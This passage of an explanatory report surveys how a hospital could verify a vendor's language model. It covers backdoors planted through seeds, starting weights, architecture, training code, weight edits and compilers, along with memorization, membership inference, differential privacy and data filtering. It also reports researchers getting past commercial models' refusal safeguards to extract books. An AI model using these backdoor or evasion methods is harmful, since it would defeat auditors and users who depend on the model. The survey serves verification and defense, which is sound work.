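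Their own construction avoids this problem and works for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. The key lets the trainer make a large change to any input while the output stays almost the same, so a model that compares scans could miss a difference that matters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing whether the backdoor is there. Malicious training differs from honest training only in the random numbers used for the first layer.

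Language models have received less attention. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) shows how to plant backdoors in networks that the developer has scrambled to protect its secrets, and extends the idea to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the scrambling far too inefficient for practical use. No one has yet proved or disproved that tampering with the random numbers alone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a language model trained in the usual way.

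### Starting weights

A trainer who already has a backdoored model can declare it as the starting point, train briefly on D and obtain a valid proof of training. Choi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the declared starting weights are the finished ones. Less obviously, the trainer can choose starting weights that look random but lie close to the desired result. Statistical tests of randomness are too loose to catch this reliably, but a committed seed prevents it.

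Fine-tuning starts from the original developer's weights instead of random ones, so the hospital may hope that clean data will remove whatever the developer left behind. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* by fine-tuning a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned images faded slowly, and one made by editing the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the data.

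But a malicious developer can prepare a model to withstand fine-tuning. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, by adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that it gives the same outputs but all its gradients are zero and gradient descent changes nothing. A buyer would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but most natural versions of their signature backdoor also resist gradient descent, so the hospital can't count on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

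### Architecture and training code

Bober-Irizar and colleagues hid a backdoor in an image classifier's architecture, the fixed arrangement of operations in which the weights are used. The backdoor was a detector for a small checkerboard pattern, placed on a path from the input image to the output that had no trainable weights. The classifier was 80% accurate on ordinary images and 10% accurate, no better than chance, when the pattern appeared in a corner. Discarding all the weights and retraining the network on pictures of faces did not remove the backdoor.

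The attacker in these experiments could make the model fail but not choose which wrong answer it gave. The backdoor also needs that direct path from input to output, which a reviewer can look for. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes a different danger for the hospital, which is that a rigged architecture can leak one user's results to another if a server processes their requests together.

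An attacker can also insert a backdoor through the training code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied an attacker who could not change the dataset or see the finished model, but had tampered with the code that computes the loss. That code created poisoned inputs while the model trained. The hash of D would match throughout. A completeness claim would be false, because those inputs influenced the weights without being in D, but a record that only hashes each batch as it leaves the dataset would not reveal this.

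A proof of training commits the trainer to a declared architecture and code, so an intruder can't secretly substitute others. Somebody still has to read the declared versions, as with the update rule.

### Changes after training

An attacker with access to the finished weights can edit them directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider this a lower priority than poisoning, because crude edits leave obvious traces, such as many zeros or a sudden rise in the loss. They worry more about someone replacing the whole model with a poisoned one, and recommend signing each checkpoint and comparing checksums.

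More careful edits are harder to spot. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) modified trained image classifiers of three common designs. On one standard set of photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Assuming that faint patterns in random data are hard to find, they also proved that no efficient detector can succeed, even with full access to the weights.

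However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce weights with this noise. Their own method adds a backdoor by changing only the output layer of a trained classifier. The backdoor resisted several defenses, including fine-tuning combined with removing inactive weights. They conjecture, but have not proved, that it is undetectable, assuming the inspector has no clean model for comparison.

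If a proof of training ends with a hash of the finished weights, checking the model against that hash exposes any later edit, even one that an inspector with only the edited file could not detect.

The running program can be wrong even when the hash matches, because a compiler has to translate the model into instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a compiler that adds a backdoor during this step. The trigger worked every time, and the model's outputs on ordinary inputs did not change. For text, the trigger was a pattern of word spacing that never occurs in Wikipedia. The attack leaves the data, the training run and the original weights untouched, so the vendor would also have to attest the compiler or the compiled program. Clifford and colleagues also mention earlier work on backdoors that stay dormant until someone rounds the weights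 to a lower precision.

### Which claims close which routes

The last two columns of the table assume that the vendor also provides a proof of training, because without one nobody could check that the vendor had used the agreed seed or starting weights.

| Route | Signed dataset | Completeness claim | Proof of training | Seed the trainer could not choose | Trusted starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
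| Order and selection of records | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tampered random numbers | No | No | No | Yes | Only for weights drawn before training |
| Architecture | No | No | Only if someone reviews the declared design | No | No |
| Training code | No | Only for inputs that the code creates | Only if someone reviews the declared code | No | No |
| Starting weights | No | No | No | Yes for random weights, no for a pretrained model | Yes |
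| Edits to the finished weights | No | No | Yes, if the delivered file matches | No | No |
| Compilation | No | No | Only if it extends to the compiled program | No | No |

A signed dataset closes none of these routes, and a completeness claim closes only part of one. A proof of training with a public seed closes several, including some that inspection may never close. For example, a trainer who has to use public random numbers can't plant the Fourier model's hidden direction, which even an inspector with every weight can't efficiently find.

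But the proof has to cover more than a small sample of training steps. In the experiments on data order, most models learned the backdoor after three to five batches chosen by the attacker. If five steps were falsified, replaying a random 1% of all steps would miss all of them about 95% of the time.

Poisoned data can't hide a backdoor as well as tampered random numbers can. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers and affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can install the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule became usable by the attacker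 and recoverable by the defender at the same time. When the rule was cryptographically hard, the attacker couldn't use it and the defender couldn't recover it.

This suggests using proofs to cover the random choices and later edits, and concentrating inspection on the data, the architecture and the code. Poisoning is still not easy to detect. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, and getting them is often the hardest part.

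### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some routes stay open, the hospital could try to neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

The paper's simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and you want 17 + 25. You pick a random number, say 60, and ask for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60, which gives 77 and 65. Then you ask for 77 + 65 and get 42, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An error planted at 17 + 25 does no harm because you never ask the program for that sum directly.

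The method depends on a known relationship between the right answers to different questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simpler rules, such as shallow decision trees. These methods need only query access, and they work however maliciously the model was built, provided that it is accurate on average. But nobody knows a formula that relates the right summary of one patient's notes to the right summaries of other notes, so the method doesn't help with the hospital's language model.

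Adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's outputs requires less structure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can neutralize triggers that are small compared with the noise. However, a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that the trainer can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input, which makes averaging useless there.

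No defense can work for every possible model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers whose strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When computing power is limited, defending against them can be easier than learning the task from scratch, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Kaneko points out that the impossible cases need an attacker who chooses the model's function directly. A vendor has far less freedom to do that if it must prove every training step and train with public random numbers and code that others have read.

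## Memorization and membership

The hospital's second question was whether the model has stored particular training items, such as one patient's record. Knowing whether the record was in the training data does not settle this. In experiments, models have failed to repeat some items they trained on and have repeated others they did not train on.

Researchers measure memorization in two main ways. To test for verbatim extraction, they take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use a graded version that computes the probability of the exact continuation:

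p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th correct token after all the earlier ones. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p, the probability of reproducing all of it, is at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts.

Counterfactual memorization is the difference that one record makes. A researcher trains many models with record x in the data and many without it, then subtracts:

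mem(x) = (average accuracy on x with x in the data) − (average accuracy on x without it)

The two measures can disagree. Models might predict 95% of the tokens in a standard discharge instruction if they trained on that copy and 94% if they didn't, because thousands of other letters contain the same words. Extraction succeeds, but mem(x) is only 0.01. For a patient's phone number, the figures might be 60% and 10%, so mem(x) is 0.5. Mem(x) is closer to what a patient worries about, but calculating it requires retraining.

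Every combination of presence in the data and appearance in the output occurs in practice:

| | The model produces the text | The model does not produce the text |
|---|---|---|
| The text was in the data | Llama 3.1 70B, with nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B, with nearly all of the novel *Sandman Slim* |
| The text was not in the data | Retrained models, with up to 40% of the passages deleted from their data | Llama 3.1 70B, with a book published after its training |

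### Deleted text that comes back

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether deleting a text stops a model from producing it. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded which 50-token passages it completed exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 passages. For each model, they deleted every exact copy of the passages it had completed and retrained from scratch. The retrained models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

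The main reason is that the data still contained near-copies, which an exact match (like a hash) misses. Liu and colleagues searched for the sources of a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% of the passages survived. Many of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed a complex passage independently.

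Much of the memorized text is also harmless. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on a billion-parameter model and reports that many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other boilerplate.

A five-token rule makes an exclusion claim much stronger, but it is hard to use on medical text because a phrase like "the patient was admitted to" would match part of almost every note. It also works only if the trainer is honest. Liu and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately build fine-tuning data that passes such overlap checks and still trains a model to reproduce a chosen text.

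Exclusion works much better when the data contains no related text. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages in one book had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. Another model, Phi 4, had not trained on whole copyrighted books but could still complete a few passages from one. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

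A patient's insurance number is more like the 2025 book, if it appears nowhere else. If neither the number nor anything derived from it reached the training run or the starting weights, the model can produce it only by chance. The patient's medical history is harder to exclude, because doctors copy it from one note to the next and into letters to other clinics.

### Training text that stays hidden

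Conversely, a text's presence in the training data usually doesn't mean that it can be extracted from the model. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used. They could extract very little of most books from most models.

One extreme exception was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. 91% of the book was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, counting only passages that the model generates with a probability of at least 1%. The first few words of *Harry Potter* were enough to make the model generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. Pythia 12B was also trained on Books3, yet only 0.4% of *Harry Potter* was extractable from it. So a true claim that a book was in the training data is compatible with the model storing almost all of the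 book or almost none of it.

An average extraction rate does not show this difference. The rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3. A vendor could accurately report a similarly low rate for a set of medical records even if the model had stored one patient's file in full.

Commercial products add safeguards against repeating training text, but these can fail. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, and in the best runs they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards only for the Claude and GPT models.

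These figures cannot be used to rank the four models because the settings differed. Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced all four, so the results show that safeguards can fail but not how often they fail today.

The 4.0% result also shows why the hospital can't treat a failed extraction as proof that the model hasn't stored a record, although a successful one is evidence that it has. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which might mean that it had not stored the rest or only that it had learned to refuse. Even without refusals, the result depends on the prompt. Cooper and colleagues extracted more text when they gave the model longer openings, though the gains leveled off.

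### Guessing what was in the data

Since the training data doesn't determine the model's output, the hospital might instead use the model's behavior to check the vendor's attestation. Membership inference attempts this by guessing from a model's outputs or weights whether an item was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on small classifiers, including some trained on hospital discharge records.

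The simplest method computes the model's loss on an item and classifies the item as a training member if the loss is low. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains that training lowers the loss on the training data, so items with low loss are more likely to come from it. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Stronger methods correct for this by training reference models, some with the item and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

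Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran one of the strongest membership inference attacks at an unusually large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to one billion parameters, and measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

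For models trained once on each text, with a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC for detecting members ranged from about 0.55 to 0.70. Repetition made members easier to detect. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass through the data to 0.80 after the tenth. Whether an individual text was classified as a member often depended on the random seed.

Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores for one model, 713 were in its training data. This is better than guessing, since half of all the candidates were members. But an auditor who accused the trainer of using all 1,000 would be wrong about 287 of them. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 in practice, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can therefore show statistical traces of a record without being likely to repeat it.

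### The missing false-positive rate

Suppose a vendor attests that it excluded the records of 10,000 patients who withdrew their consent, and the hospital tests every record for membership. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would flag about 100 records even if the vendor were telling the truth. The hospital can't interpret the flags unless it knows that rate.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders can't determine the false-positive rate of a membership test on a large commercial model. This rate is the probability that the test gives a positive result for a model trained without the item being tested. Measuring it requires training such models, but outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and each run would be far too expensive.

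Estimating the rate on articles published after training ended, as some researchers do, doesn't solve the problem. Those articles mention new people and events, so they are harder for the model to predict than older articles, including ones that weren't in its training data.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to the Osborne version, because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter so often. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the book.

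This argument is convincing for an outsider who knows nothing about the training data. It is weaker when the vendor has made a completeness claim, because "this model trained only on D, by this procedure" describes exactly the models that the hospital needs for comparison. An auditor with access to D could train 99 more models the same way with new random seeds, then compare the loss on the withdrawn treatment guideline across all 100. If the claim is true, the vendor's model is another random draw and has a 1% chance of having the lowest loss. Training that many models is practical for a small fine-tuning job, but not for pretraining. The auditor would have to choose the text in advance, because searching through enough texts would eventually turn up one with an unusually low loss.

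### Chance fixed before training

Data owners can avoid the problem by adding something random to their data before anyone trains on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that attaches a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to each article. The publisher later ranks the real number against the alternatives by how likely the model finds each one. If the model did not train on the canary, the real number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. When there are |X| possible canaries and the publisher requires a rank of k or better,

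false-positive rate ≤ k/|X|

With a billion possible numbers and a required rank in the top 1,000, the false positive rate is at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to retrain anything or know what else was in the data. However, the canary must not spread to other pages, or the model could learn it from them.

Data taggants apply the same idea to images. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) generate images of random noise, give each a random label, and keep these pairs secret. They then slightly alter about 0.1% of the real training images so that a model trained on the dataset tends to give the noise images their secret labels. In their tests, the classifier chose among 1,000 labels and the owner used ten secret pairs. For each pair, a model not trained on the dataset has a 1% chance of ranking the secret label among its top ten answers. The chance that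 it does so for at least five of the ten pairs is about one in 40 million.

Zhang and colleagues also accept statistical watermarks and the extraction of long passages as proof of training. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that extraction shows only that the model learned the passage or a close copy, which may not refute a claim about one exact file. A trainer may also contest the result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers how a model owner could answer such an accusation, for example with a forged training log.

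A hospital could put canaries in its records before sharing them for a limited purpose. If one later turned up in another product, the hospital would have strong evidence against the vendor's exclusion claim. A negative result would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because a model may learn almost nothing from a number that appeared once in its training data. The method also can't help with records the hospital shared years ago without a canary.

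### The order of the data as a fingerprint

Trainers usually shuffle their data, which provides randomness that the data owner didn't have to plan. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model remembers text it saw recently in training slightly better than text it saw earlier. The overfitting test for checkpoints relies on a similar effect, but the palimpsestic test needs only the finished model.

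The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each of many training passages and checks whether passages that came later in training tend to score higher. If the model is independent of that training run, its scores can correlate with the shuffled order only by chance, so the tester can calculate the false-positive rate exactly. The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models against the training order of the original models. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

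They also found an error in a data declaration. According to the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, its developers removed duplicate documents from the data. The test indicated that the model was trained on the version with duplicates, and the probability of such a match arising by chance was 10⁻⁶⁰.

The test could therefore check whether a vendor used the declared dataset in the declared order. The vendor must commit to the order before training, since otherwise it could sort the records afterwards to fit the finished model. A match would be evidence that the vendor trained on the dataset as a whole, but would not show that it used every record. Nor would a match show that the declaration was complete, because the vendor could train on the whole dataset in the right order and add other data.

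### Limiting what one record can do

Differential privacy takes a different approach. Instead of asking which records were in the data, it uses a training procedure that limits the effect of every record. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item and any set O of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε limits how much one item can multiply the probability of any result. The number δ, which should be extremely small, allows for rare exceptions. The bound also covers anything someone later computes from the model, including its answers to prompts.

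At ε = 2, the multiplier e^ε is about 7.4. Let O be the set of models that output a patient's random nine-digit insurance number in response to a certain prompt. A model trained without the patient's record that always guesses nine digits would be right with probability one in a billion. If the record is included in training, the probability is at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. Differential privacy therefore supplies a bridging premise that holds for every possible dataset.

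The usual procedure, called DP-SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. Include each record in the batch with a small, fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient of each record separately. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to the total for each weight.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

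If the clipping threshold C is 1, clipping changes three gradients with lengths 0.5, 3 and 40 to lengths 0.5, 1 and 1. This limits the effect of an unusual record, which would normally be outsized. The added noise then makes it difficult to tell whether the record was in the batch. Accounting software adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps to get ε and δ.

Limiting memorization also weakens the behavioral checks described above. If a vendor protects single records well, an outsider will find it nearly impossible to tell from the model's behavior whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, if a membership test has a false-positive rate of 1% for one record, its chance of detecting that record in a model trained with ε = 2 is at most about 7.4%.

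### Proving that the trainer followed the procedure

The hospital can't establish differential privacy by testing the model. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, note that such tests give only lower bounds on the privacy loss, since a better attack might reveal more. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves the stronger result that, if secure digital signatures exist, every private training procedure has a counterpart that looks the same to anyone who queries the finished model but reveals the training data to whoever holds a secret key.

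A proof of training can rule this out by checking the procedure. In Confidential-DPproof, the trainer commits to the dataset and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran DP-SGD correctly, including the random selection of records and the noise. Shamsabadi and colleagues used it to train a classifier of small photographs in about 100 hours, with 91% accuracy, ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A newer system, *VeriDP*, proves that the gradients, clipping, averaging and noise were computed correctly at every step. Spot-checking 1% of the steps would not be enough, because a single step without clipping or noise could expose a record.

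A public seed helps against backdoors but would be a problem here, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and undo the protection. The random numbers have to be secret and outside the trainer's control. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Confidential-DPproof uses a cryptographic protocol to generate an unbiased seed. VeriDP also keeps the randomness hidden while proving that the trainer generated the noise correctly.

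If a vendor applies differential privacy to fine-tuning alone, the model may still repeat records that the original developer used in pretraining.

### VaultGemma and the problem of copies

A language model can have a differential privacy guarantee from the start of pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

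The noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.61 times the clipping limit, which would not hide a sequence well from someone who knew it was in a given batch. But the dataset had 13 trillion tokens, and if training drew on all of it, each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any particular batch. This uncertainty provides much of the privacy.

Google tested about a million samples from the training data and detected no memorization, even when it counted continuations that differed from the original text by up to 10%. The same test detected some memorization in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. Google has published the settings and the weights, but no cryptographic proof that it followed the procedure, so outsiders have to trust its account.

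The guarantee applies to one sequence at a time, and it weakens quickly when the same information appears in several. For k copies, the multiplier becomes e^(kε), and δ grows as well. The table applies this rule to the nine-digit insurance number, using VaultGemma's parameters:

| Copies in the data | Largest multiplier | Upper limit on the chance of revealing the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 130 million |
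| 3 | 403 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 485 million | 49% |

With ten copies, the multiplier is e^20. The upper limit then exceeds 100% for any result that already had a chance of more than about one in 485 million, so the bound is practically useless. The model may still not reveal the number, but the guarantee no longer rules out that it will.

Repeated documents are a practical problem for VaultGemma's guarantee, which treats each repeat as a separate item. The model's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Training also splits long documents into several sequences, so a single long patient file could count as many items even without any copying.

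Although the theorem holds for any dataset, a claim about the data is still useful because the hospital needs to know how many items can contain information about one patient. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) notes that the trainer chooses the data in Confidential-DPproof, and suggests that the trainer prove each record carries a valid signature from one individual. If the vendor then put everything about a patient into one record, or clipped each patient's total contribution instead of each note's, the guarantee would protect the patient rather than a single note. Notes about relatives could still reveal something about the patient.

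The protection greatly reduces accuracy. On a trivia test, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, and 6.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Some of the difference may come from other improvements in Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe.

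Some loss is unavoidable, because differential privacy can't distinguish private facts from useful ones. If only one case report in the data describes a dangerous drug interaction, the procedure limits what the model can learn from it as strictly as it limits what the model can learn about a patient's phone number.

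## Capabilities and missing data

The hospital's third question was which tasks the model can perform, including those nobody meant it to learn. Suppose the hospital runs a microbiology laboratory and worries that someone might ask the model to help misuse a dangerous pathogen. The vendor answers that it left all text on that subject out of D, so the model cannot help. Even if the vendor can prove the omission, whether its conclusion follows depends on what "cannot" means.

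A capability is something a model can do when someone makes a reasonable effort to elicit it. It differs from stored knowledge, which the model can supply from its weights alone. A model whose training data never mentioned a drug may still answer questions about it correctly when the prompt includes the drug's leaflet. A capability also differs from default behavior, because a model that refuses a question may answer it after someone rewords the question or briefly fine-tunes the model.

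"Reasonable effort" needs a budget, b. C(M, X, b) is the highest success rate on task X that anyone can get from model M with prompts, worked examples, search tools or fine-tuning that cost at most b. The best result testers get within that budget is only a lower bound on C. The budget must be far below the cost of training a new model, because anyone with that much money could teach X to a model with random weights.

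With this definition, the vendor's argument has four lines:

1. The training data contains nothing about X.
2. A model does not learn X from data about other things.
3. Nobody can add X afterwards within the budget b.
4. So C(M, X, b) is low.

An attestation supports only the claim that the training data contain nothing about X, and only in part. The vendor could prove that it ran a declared filter over every record, because the filter is a program, but this wouldn't prove that the filter was good enough to catch every record about X.

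### How well filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) produced the best evidence for the vendor's argument. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Another language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. One version of the filter discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main corpus. The other did the same for the main corpus, but for the last 50 billion tokens it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

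The effect of filtering was hard to measure with the standard test, which has four-way multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no decline in general knowledge or common sense.

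The filtered models were also unusually hard to teach the missing subject. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those later safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found a smaller effect. The team used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then topped up the filtered dataset so that the filtered and unfiltered models in each pair trained on the same number of examples. The score on hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin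 over chance. Scores for prose, code and natural science did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the experiment can't show much about models with a lot of it. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

Two studies from 2026 extend these results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. On medical text, they were only as good as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computation. Outside medicine,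 only biology scores fell, and only slightly.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The models, which had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting viral sequences, while their performance on other proteins barely changed. The decline varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77% of the decline in sequence prediction, and some families showed almost no decline in a separate test of predicting the effects of mutations.

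Both studies found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Larger filtered models still know more about the missing subject than smaller ones, but unfiltered models improve faster, so the gap widens. A growing gap shouldn't much reassure a hospital that cares about the absolute level of a dangerous ability.

Data filtering has had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

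### What a filter leaves behind

A filter can miss a subject that appears only in fragments. Rathi and Radford note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A filter that judges whole documents must either keep those documents or throw away a lot of good English. This was one of their reasons for filtering individual tokens.

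A classifier also looks for text about X, whereas the developer wants to remove text that helps a model do X. Rathi and Radford note that these sets overlap but are not identical, because some text improves a model's performance in a subject it never mentions. Tests at Anthropic showed how much the two can differ. The classifier that best recognized harmful text did extremely well on a set of documents written for testing. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second stage in the real pipeline, the trained model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real pretraining documents were too different from the test documents.

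The vendor can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removal, which discards more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this can work well if the developer has enough computing power. So the hospital should ask for the filter's accuracy, its threshold, and its effect on a trained model.

### Learning X from other data

Even a filter that removes every explicit statement of a fact can leave enough hints for a model to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Three such distances are enough to fix a point on a map, and the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. The ability was unreliable, particularly in small models and for complicated patterns. *Open Technical Problems* still treats it as an open question whether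 a model could acquire a dangerous capability this way from filtered data, and how that would change with the model's size.

In the newer protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues measured something similar by comparing models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without any viral proteins. The filtered models therefore gained about 36% of the improvement from other proteins alone, although the estimate is uncertain (13% to 60%). Some of this transfer is unavoidable because viruses and their hosts follow the same chemistry.

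In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried training models on deliberately false text about biological threats, hoping to make them harder to teach later. The false text often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models use shortcuts in the test. If so, the text taught them no real biology, but a hospital that saw only the scores could not know that.

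A model can also combine skills to produce information that was removed from its training data. If the vendor removed every document about children's doses of a certain drug, the model may still know that the dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that a typical six-year-old weighs about 20 kilograms, and how to multiply. It can then work out a dose of 200 milligrams. The model can do this calculation even if no document describes it, so a filter may have no document about it to remove. With 1,000 separate skills there are 499,500 possible pairs, most of which nobody has written about.

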